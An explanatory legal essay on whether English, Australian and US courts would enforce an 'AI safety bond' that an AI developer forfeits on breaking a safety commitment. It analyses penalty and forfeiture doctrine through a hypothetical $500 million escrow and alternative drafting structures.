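# Would a Court Enforce an AI Safety Bond? Penalty Rules and Relief Against Forfeiture

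## What an AI safety bond is and why a court might refuse to enforce it

An AI safety bond is a sum of money, or some other asset, that an AI developer agrees to lose if it breaks a stated safety commitment. The commitment might be to test a model before release, to protect it against theft to a given standard, or to stop training at a certain level of capability. The full amount at stake is the bonded sum, and the person or body that can claim it on breach is the beneficiary. An independent third party, called an escrow agent, would probably hold the money in the meantime.

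Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries refuse to enforce a penalty, meaning a sum payable on breach that is excessive under the governing law's test. A bonded sum has to be large to change a developer's behavior, but breaking a safety commitment will often cause no quantifiable loss. A developer could therefore sign the bond, break the commitment, and then make a credible argument in court that it owes nothing.

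As of December 2026, no AI developer appears to have posted a safety bond. If none has, no court has ruled on one, and predictions of how a court would treat one must rest on older cases about other contracts.

Two proposals resemble an AI safety bond. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) sketch an escrow for a state, in which the US would hand money, assets or computing power to a third party and get them back only if it did not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries. They call the idea speculative and list three difficulties: when to return the assets, how much to put in, and the chance that a country with powerful AI would simply take the assets back by force. A developer could similarly try to recover its bond through a lawsuit. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a mathematical model of how to govern AI agents, includes a bond that the company deploying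 an agent loses on verified harm. Because that bond is tied to an actual loss, it is easier for a lawyer to defend than a safety bond, which a developer loses on breach whether or not harm follows.

### How it differs from catastrophe bonds and insurance

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues for AI catastrophe bonds, which investors buy as they would ordinary bonds. Investors put money into a company set up only to hold it, and the developer pays them a regular coupon, much like an insurance premium. If a defined AI disaster happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, and the money they lose goes towards covering the damage. The article roughly estimates the coupon at 10 to 14 percent a year, so $500 million of cover would cost $50 to $70 million annually.

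With a safety bond of the same size, the developer puts up the $500 million itself. The trigger is also different. The developer loses all of the money if it breaks its promise, even if no harm results, and gets all of it back if it keeps its promise, even if it causes a disaster.

Liability insurance also moves the cost of harm from the developer to an insurer. It can still encourage care, as AI Frontiers points out, because insurers can insist on inspections and charge riskier customers more. But it pays claims for harm already done. A safety bond works only if losing it hurts the developer, so insuring against that loss would defeat most of its purpose.

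### Why put money behind a promise

The argument for a safety bond starts from the fact that a company can rewrite its own safety policy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards once a model crossed a capability threshold, and it committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not provide them. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the higher requirements alone. The new version added a roadmap of goals that the company called "nonbinding but publicly-declared". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing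 development*, a board member contrasted the more flexible approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", which is roughly what a safety bond is meant to do to a company.

This episode matters less than it may seem. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the policy institute GovAI, Williams and Freund note that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors were not meeting similar standards. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they stress that the company lowered none of its existing safeguards. In April Anthropic (2026) added a line to the policy confirming that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). In an accompanying essay,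 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the company's recent voluntary actions as first steps that "we hope to formalize over time".

But the company decides whether and for how long to delay, and whether to change the policy again. By July 2026 the policy had reached its ninth version (3.4), and Anthropic (2026) still presents it as "a voluntary framework". By contrast, a developer ordinarily cannot change a contract without the other side's consent.

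Other companies' records suggest the same. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 companies an average score of 53 percent on promises made to the US government from 2023 on, which carried no penalty for noncompliance. The scores counted only what the companies had themselves published by the end of 2024, so a low score may reflect a lack of disclosure as much as broken promises. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a group that tracks such policies, gives more direct examples. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released one that did so 71.9 percent of the time, on the ground that the model was meant for coding.

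The law adds little pressure so far. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher compares with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the commitments six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 leave the companies to regulate themselves.

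Money may still be the wrong remedy. A bond would make it expensive to ignore a rule and hard to rewrite one, but it would not end arguments about what the rule means. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without clearly meeting the standard its own framework seemed to require, and replied that the wording was ambiguous. If Anthropic is right that a company that holds back alone just falls behind, few developers will want to post a large bond unless their rivals do too.

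### A $500 million example

Suppose a developer puts $500 million in escrow for a charity that works on AI safety. The developer promises not to release any model above a set capability threshold until an outside evaluator has reported on that model. If it breaks the promise, the charity gets the money.

The developer builds such a model and releases it three weeks before the report is ready. The report finds no problem, and nobody is harmed. The charity claims the $500 million, but the developer refuses to give it up.

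The example is deliberately simple. Everyone agrees that the model was above the threshold and that the release came before the report, so the only dispute is about the money. In practice, the parties might well dispute the threshold too. Anthropic, for example, found its own pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". This is a case of breach without measurable loss, meaning that a safety commitment was broken but nobody can prove a financial loss.

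Whether $500 million is a lot depends on what it is compared with. It is five hundred times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, but only about 0.6 percent of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public in November 2026. For deterrence, the relevant comparisons are with the developer's wealth and what it stands to gain from an early release. Courts, however, have traditionally compared the sum with the beneficiary's loss, so any sum looks enormous if the beneficiary has lost nothing.

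### Penalties, liquidated damages and forfeitures

Lawyers call what the developer promised to do, here to wait for the report, its primary obligation. What it must do or lose for breaking that promise, here to give up the $500 million, is its secondary obligation. The penalty rule applies only to secondary obligations. The UK Supreme Court explained in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015) that judges use the rule only to control the remedy for breaking a bargain, not to review whether the bargain was fair.

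Courts do enforce liquidated damages, a sum that the parties fix in advance as compensation for breach. A builder might agree, for instance, to pay $10,000 for each day a hotel opens late, where the owner expects to lose about that much in bookings. If the figure were $1 million a day, a court might well call it a penalty. It would then ignore the clause, and the owner would have to prove its actual loss. The charity in the example would recover almost nothing this way, because its actual loss is about zero.

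A forfeiture is the loss of property or of a right because of a breach, as when a tenant loses a lease for breaking its terms. Unlike a penalty clause, a forfeiture clause stays valid, but a judge may grant relief against forfeiture, restoring what the party lost, usually on condition that it cures the breach and pays for any damage. The $500 million might look like either a penalty or a forfeiture, since the developer has already parted with it. The judges in *Cavendish* thought one clause might be both, but did not decide the point.

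Both doctrines come from an old split in the English legal system. For centuries the common-law courts applied fairly rigid rules and mostly awarded money. The Court of Chancery, under the Lord Chancellor, applied a separate body of rules called equity and could forbid someone to enforce a legal right when doing so would be unconscionable. The same judges now apply both bodies of rules in England and most US states, but the two approaches to penalties never fully merged, and they still differ on the issue the example raises.

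### The penal bond

A safety bond is legally similar to the penal bond, which English lawyers were using five hundred years ago. A penal bond was a promise under seal to pay a fixed sum (called the penal sum in older cases) that became void if the debtor performed a specified act. For example, a carpenter might seal a bond for £100 that becomes void if he finishes a barn by 29 September. If he finishes a day late, he owes the full £100.

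By the early sixteenth century, according to *Cavendish*, creditors commonly took such bonds to secure all kinds of performance. The bonds were attractive because the holder could sue for a debt without proving any loss, and could name a sum well above what a breach would cost him. The common-law courts enforced these bonds as written, so they would have let the charity collect its $500 million.

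The Court of Chancery, by contrast, reasoned that the holder of the carpenter's bond wanted a barn, and that the £100 was security in case he did not get it. So it stopped the holder from collecting the full sum, provided the debtor paid the holder's actual damages with interest and costs. The classic statement of this principle came late, from Lord Thurlow in *Sloman v Walter* (1783). He held that where the parties insert a penalty to secure some other object, that object is the main point of the deed and the penalty is an accessory, included "only to secure the damage really incurred".

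This left claimants with two courts to deal with, one for the bond and one for the true loss. Towards the end of the seventeenth century the common-law judges began, tentatively, to halt claims on bonds for money debts once the debtor offered the debt, interest and costs. Parliament then extended the practice:

- The Administration of Justice Act 1696 covered bonds that secured other promises as well as debts. The claimant could set out the breaches and have a court assess the real damages. The court still gave judgment on the bond, but the claimant could not enforce that judgment once the debtor had paid the assessed amount.
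- The Administration of Justice Act 1705 let the debtor pay the actual loss, with interest and costs, into court and rely on the payment as a defence.

Parliament had framed both Acts as a convenience for claimants, but by the 1790s judges were treating the procedure as compulsory, and anyone suing on a bond had to plead and prove damages. Debtors no longer needed to go to Chancery. Under this approach, the developer in the example would pay the charity's loss, which is nil, plus some legal costs, and keep the rest of the $500 million.

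There was an exception, though, that matters a great deal for safety bonds. In *Peachy v Duke of Somerset* (1720), Lord Macclesfield explained that equity relieves against a penalty because the penalty was meant only to secure money, and a court can give the creditor that money in another way. But the penalties or forfeitures in *Peachy* "were never intended by way of compensation, for there can be none". If a sum was never meant as compensation, awarding damages instead cannot give the creditor what he bargained for, so the reason for reducing the sum no longer applies. The UK Supreme Court described this exception as a lasting feature of equity's power to relieve, and cited an 1880 decision to the same effect.

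The charity would prefer this earlier law, because damages cannot turn an unexamined release into an examined one. But during the nineteenth century penal bonds fell out of use, and the common-law courts rebuilt the penalty rule around clauses that fixed damages in advance. From *Astley v Weldon* (1801) and *Kemble v Farren* (1829) onwards, they asked whether the sum was a genuine pre-estimate of loss or out of all proportion to any loss likely to follow. The charity's $500 million was never an estimate of loss. The courts' reasoning also changed. Chancery had supposed that the parties wanted security and had written something harsher than they meant. The common-law judges accepted that the parties meant to punish breach, and refused to enforce the punishment because it was contrary to public policy.

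The fact that the sum was never meant as compensation is the charity's best argument in the tradition of *Peachy*, but it is also the developer's best argument under the rule as the nineteenth-century judges left it.

### Why the example is hard

The bond is meant to deter the developer from releasing early. If the developer only had to pay the charity's provable loss, it could release early for free, and the promise would add nothing to a published policy. The sum therefore has to exceed the loss, but for two centuries judges have used such an excess to identify a penalty. A supporter of the bond can reply that a rich, well-advised company chose these terms freely and should be held to them. Some judges have been sympathetic to this argument. In 1859 Baron Martin regretted that the cases prevented him from holding people to whatever improvident bargain they had made. No one has produced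 a very convincing reason for the rule against penalties, and Lord Eldon in 1801, Sir George Jessel in 1882 and Lord Justice Diplock in 1966 all admitted that they could not find one. *Cavendish* calls the rule "an ancient, haphazardly constructed edifice", but the judges in that case kept it.

An ordinary damages claim measures the claimant's own loss, but the promise protects members of the public, who are not parties to the contract. Even if the model had gone on to cause a catastrophe, the charity might have lost nothing itself, and it could not simply sue for the total losses of strangers. This problem is deeper than the lucky outcome of the evaluation, because a worse outcome might not have fixed it.

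The outcome may also matter, depending on the court. English judges assess a clause as of the date the parties agreed to it, so a clean report three weeks after release does not by itself make the bonded sum excessive. They also now ask whether the beneficiary had a legitimate interest in performance, which can go beyond compensation, and a safety charity has an obvious interest to cite. American courts generally ask whether the sum was reasonable in light of either the loss the parties expected or the loss that actually followed. In an American court, the developer will cite the report to argue that the actual loss was zero, and the charity will have to explain how many dollars of loss the parties expected when the developer signed.

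## First question: does the penalty rule apply to the clause at all?

A court must decide whether the penalty rule applies to the clause before it considers whether $500 million is too much. If the developer's duty to pay is a primary obligation, an English court will enforce it whatever the amount, barring fraud, duress or something similar. Careful wording can often keep the clause outside the rule, but that wording changes what the developer has agreed to, and the simplest version no longer forbids early release.

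### How an English court sorts a clause

Under the UK Supreme Court's test in *Cavendish*, if a contract obliges a party to do something and to pay a fixed sum if it fails, the duty to pay is secondary and may be a penalty. If the contract requires the payment when the party doesn't do the thing, but doesn't oblige the party to do it, the duty to pay is a "conditional primary obligation" and cannot be a penalty.

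A judge could apply this to a safety bond as follows:

1. Find the event that makes the money payable. In the example, this is the release of a model before the evaluator has reported.
2. Ask whether the contract obliged the developer to avoid that event. An implied promise counts, so deleting the words "shall not release" may not be enough.
3. If the developer made no such promise, the penalty rule does not apply.
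4. If it did make one, ask what the payment is for. A sum that replaces damages is secondary. A term that sets the price of a party's performance may still be primary, even if it takes effect only on a breach.

The last step comes from the facts of *Cavendish*, where the seller of an advertising business lost the later instalments of the price because he had broken a promise not to compete. Lords Neuberger and Sumption saw this as a price adjustment, since the seller was earning those instalments partly by staying loyal. They also suggested checking the answer by considering what would happen if a judge struck out the clause. The ordinary law of damages would replace a damages clause, but nothing would replace a pricing term, so the judge would have to write the parties a new bargain. Their opinion represented three of the seven judges, so a drafter should rely on this step less than on the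 requirement of a broken promise.

That requirement rests on a unanimous House of Lords decision, *Export Credits Guarantee Department v Universal Oil Products* (1983). The department, a UK government body, had guaranteed a bank's loans for a project. In return, Universal Oil Products agreed to reimburse whatever the department paid out if the company had failed to perform its contracts with certain other parties. The department paid and claimed its money back, and the company argued that the reimbursement clause was a penalty. The company lost because it had promised the other parties that it would perform those contracts, and had promised the department only that it would pay if it didn't.

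A drafter might try to copy this arrangement. The developer would promise the evaluator that it will wait for the report, and would agree in a separate contract to pay the charity $500 million if it breaks that promise. On a literal reading of the 1983 decision, the charity's money falls outside the penalty rule. But relying on that reading would be risky. Lord Roskill stressed that the department was recovering only its actual loss, and the charity has none. A judge who sees two contracts with the same purpose, signed on the same day, may well read them as one.

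### Why the label does not settle it

Courts classify a clause by its substance, whatever the parties call it. In a 1962 case, Lord Radcliffe held that a court may override even a clear statement of the parties' intention if it does not reflect the real nature of the transaction. A sum called a "penalty" can therefore be enforceable. In 1904 the House of Lords enforced a sum that a shipbuilding contract described that way. More recently, the Delaware courts enforced a "Penalty Amount" that a company owed for selling a subsidiary too soon, according to Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, although the reported dispute was about how to value the subsidiary. The developer and the charity also cannot save a penalty by renaming it a "safety fee".

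The judges in *Cavendish* conceded that the line between primary and secondary obligations can produce capricious results and that a contract's wording can still decide a case. They accepted this because they see the penalty rule as an intrusion on freedom of contract that judges should not extend. An English court therefore seems likely to ignore a difference in vocabulary but respect a real difference in the parties' rights. For example, if the developer is truly free to release early, the difference is real because the charity has lost the right to object.

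The old penal bond shows how hard it can be to tell primary obligations from secondary ones. The carpenter with the £100 bond made no express promise to build a barn. Yet the UK Supreme Court says such bonds were primary obligations on their face, but equity treated them as secondary. So the charity gains nothing by using the old form and having the developer acknowledge a $500 million debt that is cancelled if the developer waits for the report.

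### Three ways to write the $500 million bond

The parties in the running example could write their deal in at least three ways:

- (a) The promise draft: the developer will not release a model above the threshold until the evaluator has reported on it. If it does, it loses $500 million to the charity.
- (b) The price draft: the developer may release a model above the threshold whenever it likes. If it does so before the evaluator has reported, it will pay the charity $500 million.
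- (c) The reward draft: a funder will pay the developer $500 million, or give it shares worth that much, at the end of the year if it has released no such model before the evaluator reported.

The promise draft creates a secondary obligation, and a lawyer would struggle to argue otherwise. The bond therefore depends entirely on whether the $500 million passes the governing law's test for penalties. If a judge strikes out the sum, the charity still has an ordinary claim for damages, but that claim is worth nothing. In return for taking this risk, the charity gets a real prohibition on release. If it learns of a planned release in time, it can ask a court to forbid it. English courts usually refuse to order a party to perform where damages would be an adequate remedy, but here they would be worthless, which helps the charity's case for an order.

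#### A price for early release

Under the price draft, an English court would probably treat the payment as a conditional primary obligation. The charity could then sue for the $500 million as a debt without proving any loss, and the developer could not challenge the sum as disproportionate.

But under the price draft, a developer that releases three weeks early and pays has not breached the contract, so the charity cannot ask a court to stop the release or claim damages if the release later harms it. If the developer expects to make $2 billion by beating a rival to market, the contract gives it no reason to wait. That may be acceptable for minor commitments, where a developer occasionally has a good reason to pay rather than wait. It makes much less sense for a commitment not to release a model that might help someone build a weapon, because the people who want that commitment would not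 accept $500 million instead.

It is also doubtful whether the $500 million is a price for anything. Lord St Leonards gave the classic example of a true price in 1842: a tenant rents meadow at two guineas an acre and may plough it up if he pays two guineas more. The landlord owns the meadow and gives something up when the tenant ploughs it. The charity has nothing that the developer needs. Without the contract, the developer could release its model early for free, so it would be paying $500 million for a freedom it already had. A judge could conclude that the payment's real purpose was to secure an unspoken promise to wait.

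Oddly, the developer would be the one making this argument. To invoke the penalty rule, it would have to insist that it had promised not to release early and had broken that promise. Any contract language about the developer's "commitment" to independent testing would support that argument. A careful drafter of a price clause therefore has to leave out most of the language that makes a safety bond worth announcing.

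The draft that frames the payment as a price would be stronger if the recipient had something to sell. In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer v Greenham*, a 1966 Australian case, a film distributor let cinemas show each film once and charged four times the usual fee for any extra screening. The majority treated the higher fee as the price of an option, so the penalty rule did not apply. A company that rents computing power to an AI developer could perhaps similarly charge more for running a model that nobody has evaluated.

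#### A reward for compliance

The reward draft looks safe in principle. The judges in *Cavendish* saw no reason why a party should not have to earn its pay, or part of it, by performing its obligations. On that reasoning, a developer that releases early has failed to earn the $500 million rather than lost it. The Court of Appeal had taken a similar approach in *Euro London Appointments v Claessens International* (2006), where it held that the penalty rule did not apply to a clause setting a condition that an employment agency's client had to meet before it could claim a refund. Building Law Monthly's *Penalty Clause Does Not Apply to a Sum Which Is Not Payable* calls the case a reminder that parties can evade the rule.

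English law is not completely settled here, however. In a 1974 building case, four Law Lords accepted that a clause letting a contractor withhold all payment for any breach was a penalty, but counsel had conceded the point. In the 1980s the Court of Appeal split two to one on whether the rule can ever apply to a clause that deprives someone of money due to them. The judges in *Cavendish* assumed, without deciding, that it can, and warned that they would still recognise a punishment disguised as a pricing formula. The funder should therefore tie the payment to the specific safety commitment it is paying for, and not reserve a right to keep everything after any breach of the contract.

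The larger, practical problem with the reward draft is that somebody other than the developer has to find $500 million and want the developer's compliance enough to spend it. The developer's own wealth is never at risk, and a very rich company may not much mind missing a bonus of that size. But the reward draft does give the funder an advantage in a dispute, because the funder holds the money and the developer has to sue and show that it complied.

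A court would have good reason to suspect a disguised punishment if the developer supplied the money itself, by paying the funder $500 million in January and earning it back in December. This arrangement is in substance the same as the promise draft, and paying the money first does not by itself take a clause outside the penalty rule.

### Australia's wider rule

The price draft is more vulnerable in Australia because of the High Court's decision in *Andrews v Australia and New Zealand Banking Group Limited* (2012). About 38,000 customers challenged fees the bank charged when, for example, a payment would overdraw their accounts. The trial judge held that most of these fees could not be penalties because the customers had never promised to avoid the events that triggered them. The High Court disagreed. It held that a clause may be a penalty if, in substance, it is accessory to a main stipulation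 and imposes an extra burden on a party when that stipulation fails, even if the failure is not a breach of contract.

The Australian judges reached this conclusion by looking at the history of penal bonds. The condition in a bond did not have to be a promise, or even something within the debtor's control. In 1795 Lord Kenyon observed that a bond could validly depend on whether the Pope came to England the next day. Since courts of equity had given relief on bonds without requiring a broken promise, the judges saw no reason to require a breach now. On this view, the $500 million in the price draft could easily be a penalty, because it serves to secure a delay until the report is ready.

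The charity could reply that the payment is the agreed price of a further right. The High Court of Australia accepted that such a fee is not a penalty, but did not decide whether ANZ's fees were of that kind. As with the tenant and his meadow, the charity would have to explain what right it was selling.

The charity could also argue, more persuasively, that nobody can put a money value on the independent examination of a dangerous model. Australian law still follows *Peachy v Duke of Somerset*, so the penalty doctrine does not apply at all if nobody can value the harm in money. In *Waterside Workers' Federation v Stewart* (1919), a union had given a £500 bond under which it would pay £50 each time its members went on strike. Two of the judges reasoned that a strike would almost certainly cost the employers something, but that "no one can ever tell how much loss is sustained by not doing business".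 The union therefore got no relief.

The developer would answer that the charity's loss is easy to value because it is zero. The strike in *Stewart* would have caused real losses that were hard to count, whereas the early release created a risk that did not materialise. I doubt an Australian judge would find the choice easy, but the charity's argument is respectable, and it applies equally to the promise draft and the price draft. Australia may therefore be a better place to enforce a safety bond than its wide definition of a penalty suggests.

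The UK Supreme Court considered *Andrews* three years later and declined to follow it. Besides the conflict with the 1983 decision, Lords Neuberger and Sumption gave these reasons:

- They read the history differently. In their view equity had intervened only where a bond secured a contractual obligation, so there was always a breach.
- If equity had kept a separate and wider power over penalties, it should have appeared in the cases after England merged its courts in the 1870s. They found three possible examples and thought none of them convincing.
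- The Australian definition speaks of securing compensation for a failure. If a customer has no duty to stay within a limit, it is hard to see what the bank needs compensation for.
- The wider rule would let judges review all sorts of ordinary terms, including fees for repaying a loan early and contracts under which a buyer pays for a minimum quantity of oil whether or not it takes delivery.

The historical argument is more evenly balanced than the English judges suggested. Both sides' sources show that equity sometimes gave relief on bonds that contained no express promise, but a judge could usually have implied one, so each court can cite the old cases in support. The objection about compensation seems stronger, at least for the price draft. If the developer really was free to release its model early, the charity has no obvious loss for a court to compensate.

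### Delaware and forfeiture as a condition

Courts in Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, have recently become more willing to enforce clauses that make a benefit conditional on good behavior. The leading decision is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024). Six partners left a financial firm and went to work for competitors within a year. The partnership agreement paid part of their money over the four years after they left and made each payment conditional on their not having competed. The firm withheld between just under $100,000 and more than $5 million from each partner.

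A lower court had ruled for the partners, finding that the condition restrained trade unreasonably. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that liquidated damages are a remedy for breach and that a party who fails to meet a condition has not broken a promise. The partners were free to compete, and the firm could not have used this clause to get an order stopping them, but by competing they failed to qualify for the later payments.

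The agreement also contained separate promises not to compete, which covered much of the same conduct, but the court still treated the condition separately. A lower court had found those promises unenforceable, but the firm did not need them to keep the money. The court's approach is encouraging for a drafter because it suggests that a contract could forbid an early release in one clause and make a reward conditional on waiting in another.

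Such a condition may not deter people well. The firm's internal documents, as the partners' lawyers cited them, suggest that it had used the clause to avoid paying about 40 percent of its former partners. Many people evidently considered what competing would cost them and chose to compete anyway, as one would expect if the condition worked as a price.

*Cantor Fitzgerald* involved a limited partnership, so it was unclear at first whether the ruling applied more widely. In *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court held that its principles apply outside partnerships. Rutledge, a plant manager at a car-parts company, had received company stock under agreements that required him to forfeit it if he joined a competitor within nine months of leaving. He did so, and the company sued for the proceeds of stock he had already sold. The law firm Debevoise (2024) reports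 that the court saw no distinction between benefits an employer withholds and benefits it has already paid out. Littler (2024), another law firm, likewise reads the decision as applying no stricter review when an employee has to repay something that had already vested.

Courts treat a claim for damages differently from a forfeiture condition. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Fortiline, Inc. v. McCall* (2025), an employer sued people who had allegedly broken promises not to compete. The court had already found the promises too broad to enforce by injunction. The employer argued that because it now wanted only money, the court should enforce them as readily as a forfeiture condition. The judge refused, writing that both kinds of claim "move money around because of employee competition" but that the law treats them differently because they call for different performance. The Delaware Supreme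 Court affirmed in a one-paragraph order in February 2026. Ogletree (2026) summarizes the order as confirming that an employer cannot avoid a review for reasonableness by asking for damages.

These cases offer only limited guidance, because the main dispute in all of them was whether a clause restrained trade, and a promise to wait for a safety report does not stop anyone from earning a living. In *Cantor Fitzgerald* the lower court rejected an argument based on penalties, and the partners did not pursue it. Still, the Supreme Court agreed with the lower court's classification. It also cited with approval a 2021 federal decision that an executive who had to return $200,000 in stock benefits was giving back a "supplemental benefit", not paying liquidated damages. On that reasoning, a Delaware court would probably group the promise draft with damages claims and the reward draft with forfeiture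 conditions.

Another advantage of the reward draft in Delaware is that a developer that earns shares would still be bound by its other promises after forfeiting the shares. The developer might argue that it had received nothing under the contract and that its other promises had lapsed. In February 2026 the state's Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a manager who had lost equity after being dismissed, as Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Automatic Forfeiture Provision Does Not Invalidate Contract*. The test is whether the promises were given in exchange for something when the parties signed. A developer that forfeits its shares by releasing one model early would still have to wait for the report on the next.

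### Can the developer forfeit its own money?

A safety bond puts at risk money that the developer already has. In the Delaware cases, the departing partners and employees mostly lost money or stock that the other side had given them or was going to give them. Does that difference affect whether the penalty rule applies?

Some arguments favor extending the cases. Rutledge risked losing stock he already owned, so prior ownership is evidently no obstacle. Some of the money in *Cantor Fitzgerald* came from the partners' own capital accounts, which held their share of the profits and any units they had chosen to buy. The charity's lawyer could also draft the escrow agreement to resemble the agreements in those cases. The developer would pay in $500 million and have a right to its return only if it had released no model early. If it did release one early, it would fail to meet a condition, as the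 partners did.

I think this argument would probably fail for an ordinary contract. Rutledge's stock was his, but it came from his employer as part of the bargain he later abandoned. The charity has given the developer nothing. Mayer Brown (2026), also a law firm, says the clauses Delaware has upheld offer a supplemental benefit, distinct even from the price a buyer pays for a business. *Ogletree* uses the same phrase. A Texas federal decision that the Delaware judges cited drew a similar line, at benefits "contributed by the protected party". If a condition on the return of one's own money were enough, any creditor could avoid the penalty rule by collecting the penalty in advance and promising to return it if the debtor performed.

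The partners' capital accounts are harder to explain away, but that part of the decision rested largely on a statute. Delaware allows a limited partnership agreement to impose penalties and forfeitures that an ordinary commercial contract could not. The court relied on this explicitly and noted that a parallel provision covers limited liability companies. *LKQ* extended the court's reasoning about freedom of contract to other agreements, but it could not extend the statute to them.

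This suggests a more promising structure for a developer's own money. The developer and the charity could form a Delaware limited partnership, with the developer contributing the $500 million as capital and agreeing to forfeit it if it releases a model early. Nobody appears to have tried this, and a judge might object to a partnership whose only business is to hold a penalty. But the parties could rely on a statute, and they could keep the prohibition that the price draft omits.

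The judges in *Cantor Fitzgerald* listed many states outside Delaware, including Illinois, New Jersey and Michigan, whose courts review whether a forfeiture for competing is reasonable. A drafter therefore can't assume that a condition Delaware's courts would enforce will also be enforced in another state.

### The analogy with sustainability-linked debt

A developer that wants to put its own money at risk might look instead to sustainability-linked debt. In a typical deal, a company borrows money and sets an environmental target, such as a cut in its carbon emissions. If it misses the target, its interest rate rises, often by a quarter of a percentage point. The company usually does not promise to meet the target, and missing it is not a default.

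An English court would have little difficulty with this. If the company hasn't promised to meet its target, missing it isn't a breach, and the extra interest is part of the price of the loan. The UK Supreme Court mentioned payments that vary with the standard of performance among the ordinary terms it wanted to protect from the Australian rule. Even if the company had promised to meet its target, the lender would have a decent argument for enforcing the higher rate. In *Lordsvale Finance v Bank of Zambia* (1996), a judge upheld a higher interest rate for a borrower in default, despite cases from the 1690s against such clauses, because a borrower in default is a worse credit risk. A lender could similarly argue that an AI developer is a worse credit risk if it releases models before anyone has checked them.

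A safety-linked loan looks enforceable, but it is a weak precedent for the $500 million bond. Interest is what a lender charges for the money it has supplied, whereas the charity has lent nothing, so a lump sum payable to it cannot be the price of a loan.

The amounts also differ greatly. On $2 billion of debt, an extra quarter of a point costs $5 million a year, or $50 million over ten years. For $500 million to be at stake over the same period, the developer would have to borrow $20 billion, or the rate on the $2 billion would have to rise by 2.5 points. A rise that steep would look less like a charge for credit risk, and it would matter more whether the developer had promised to wait. The developer might also avoid most of the extra interest by refinancing, unless the loan restricts early repayment.

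## How US courts test the sum

If the developer and the charity sign the promise draft, the penalty rule clearly applies, and an American judge will ask whether $500 million is a reasonable sum. Contract law in the US is mostly state law, but judges in most states start from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Courts often adopt the Restatement's wording, although it isn't a statute.

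Section 356(1), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Remedies*, lets parties fix damages in advance, but only at a sum that is reasonable given the "anticipated or actual loss" and the difficulty of proving that loss. An unreasonably large sum is a penalty.

Courts give the beneficiary more leeway when the loss is hard to prove. The owner of the late hotel expects to lose bookings but can't say whether they would have brought in $8,000 or $12,000 a day, so a judge will readily accept $10,000. If a tenant owes $5,000 in rent, the loss is already known, and a clause demanding $50,000 would fail.

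The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, has a similar test in § 2-718(1). Under the Massachusetts version, the General Court's *Section 2-718*, the judge also considers "the inconvenience or non-feasibility of otherwise obtaining an adequate remedy". A promise to delay a release is not a sale of goods, so this section doesn't govern the safety bond. But the charity could ask a judge to apply this factor anyway, because ordinary damages would give it nothing.

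### The rule for bonds

The Restatement has a separate and harsher rule for bonds. A beneficiary who wins under § 356(1) gets the whole agreed sum without proving its loss. But under § 356(2), if a bond makes a sum payable "as a penalty" when its condition doesn't occur, the beneficiary can collect only the loss this causes, up to the bonded sum. In effect, the court rewrites the document as an indemnity bond, with much the same result as under the English Act of 1696.

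The rule is old in America too. In *Bignall v. Gould* (1886), James Gould had given a $10,000 bond to Moses Bignall, who could not pay his debts. The bond would become void if three of Bignall's creditors released him from about $39,000 of debt within a year. They released none of it. Less than a month after the deadline, a bankruptcy discharge cancelled the debts anyway. The trial judge awarded Bignall one cent, and the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed.

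Gould's bond called the $10,000 both a "penal sum" and "liquidated damages". The justices looked at how the clause worked rather than at these labels. The debts ranged from less than $10 to more than $8,000, and failure to release any one of them would have made the full $10,000 payable. A sum that stays the same however small the breach is unlikely to be an estimate of loss. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly a century later in *Lake River v. Carborundum* (1985). The safety bond has a milder form of this defect, since the developer loses $500 million whether it releases the model a day early or a year early.

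But a court won't apply § 356(2) just because a document is called a bond. Hutcheson's opinion in *Fidelity & Deposit Co. of Maryland v. Walker* (1935) contrasts with *Bignall*. McCrory Stores had leased a building in Fort Worth and promised to spend at least $60,000 improving it. When McCrory missed the deadline, the owners gave it more time in return for a $100,000 bond, which a surety company guaranteed. McCrory then went bankrupt. Citing the first Restatement's version of the bond rule, the surety argued that the owners could recover only their proven loss.

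Two of the three judges disagreed and awarded the full $100,000. The bond stated that the loss would be uncertain and that the parties had fixed the sum for that reason. The owners offered testimony that doing the work themselves in an occupied building would cost them fully $100,000, and the surety offered no evidence in reply. The third judge thought the majority had misread the bond. In his view, the only default so far was about $26,000 in unpaid rent, and $100,000 for that was a penalty regardless of the bond's wording.

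A court would therefore probably apply § 356(2) to a document that acknowledges a $500 million debt, cancels it if the developer waits, and contains no sign that anyone estimated a loss. It is more likely to apply § 356(1) if the developer makes an ordinary promise and agrees to pay on breach, and the charity has evidence of how the parties arrived at the figure. The promise draft looks more like a § 356(1) document, although the developer's lawyers could quote public descriptions of it as a "safety bond" to argue otherwise.

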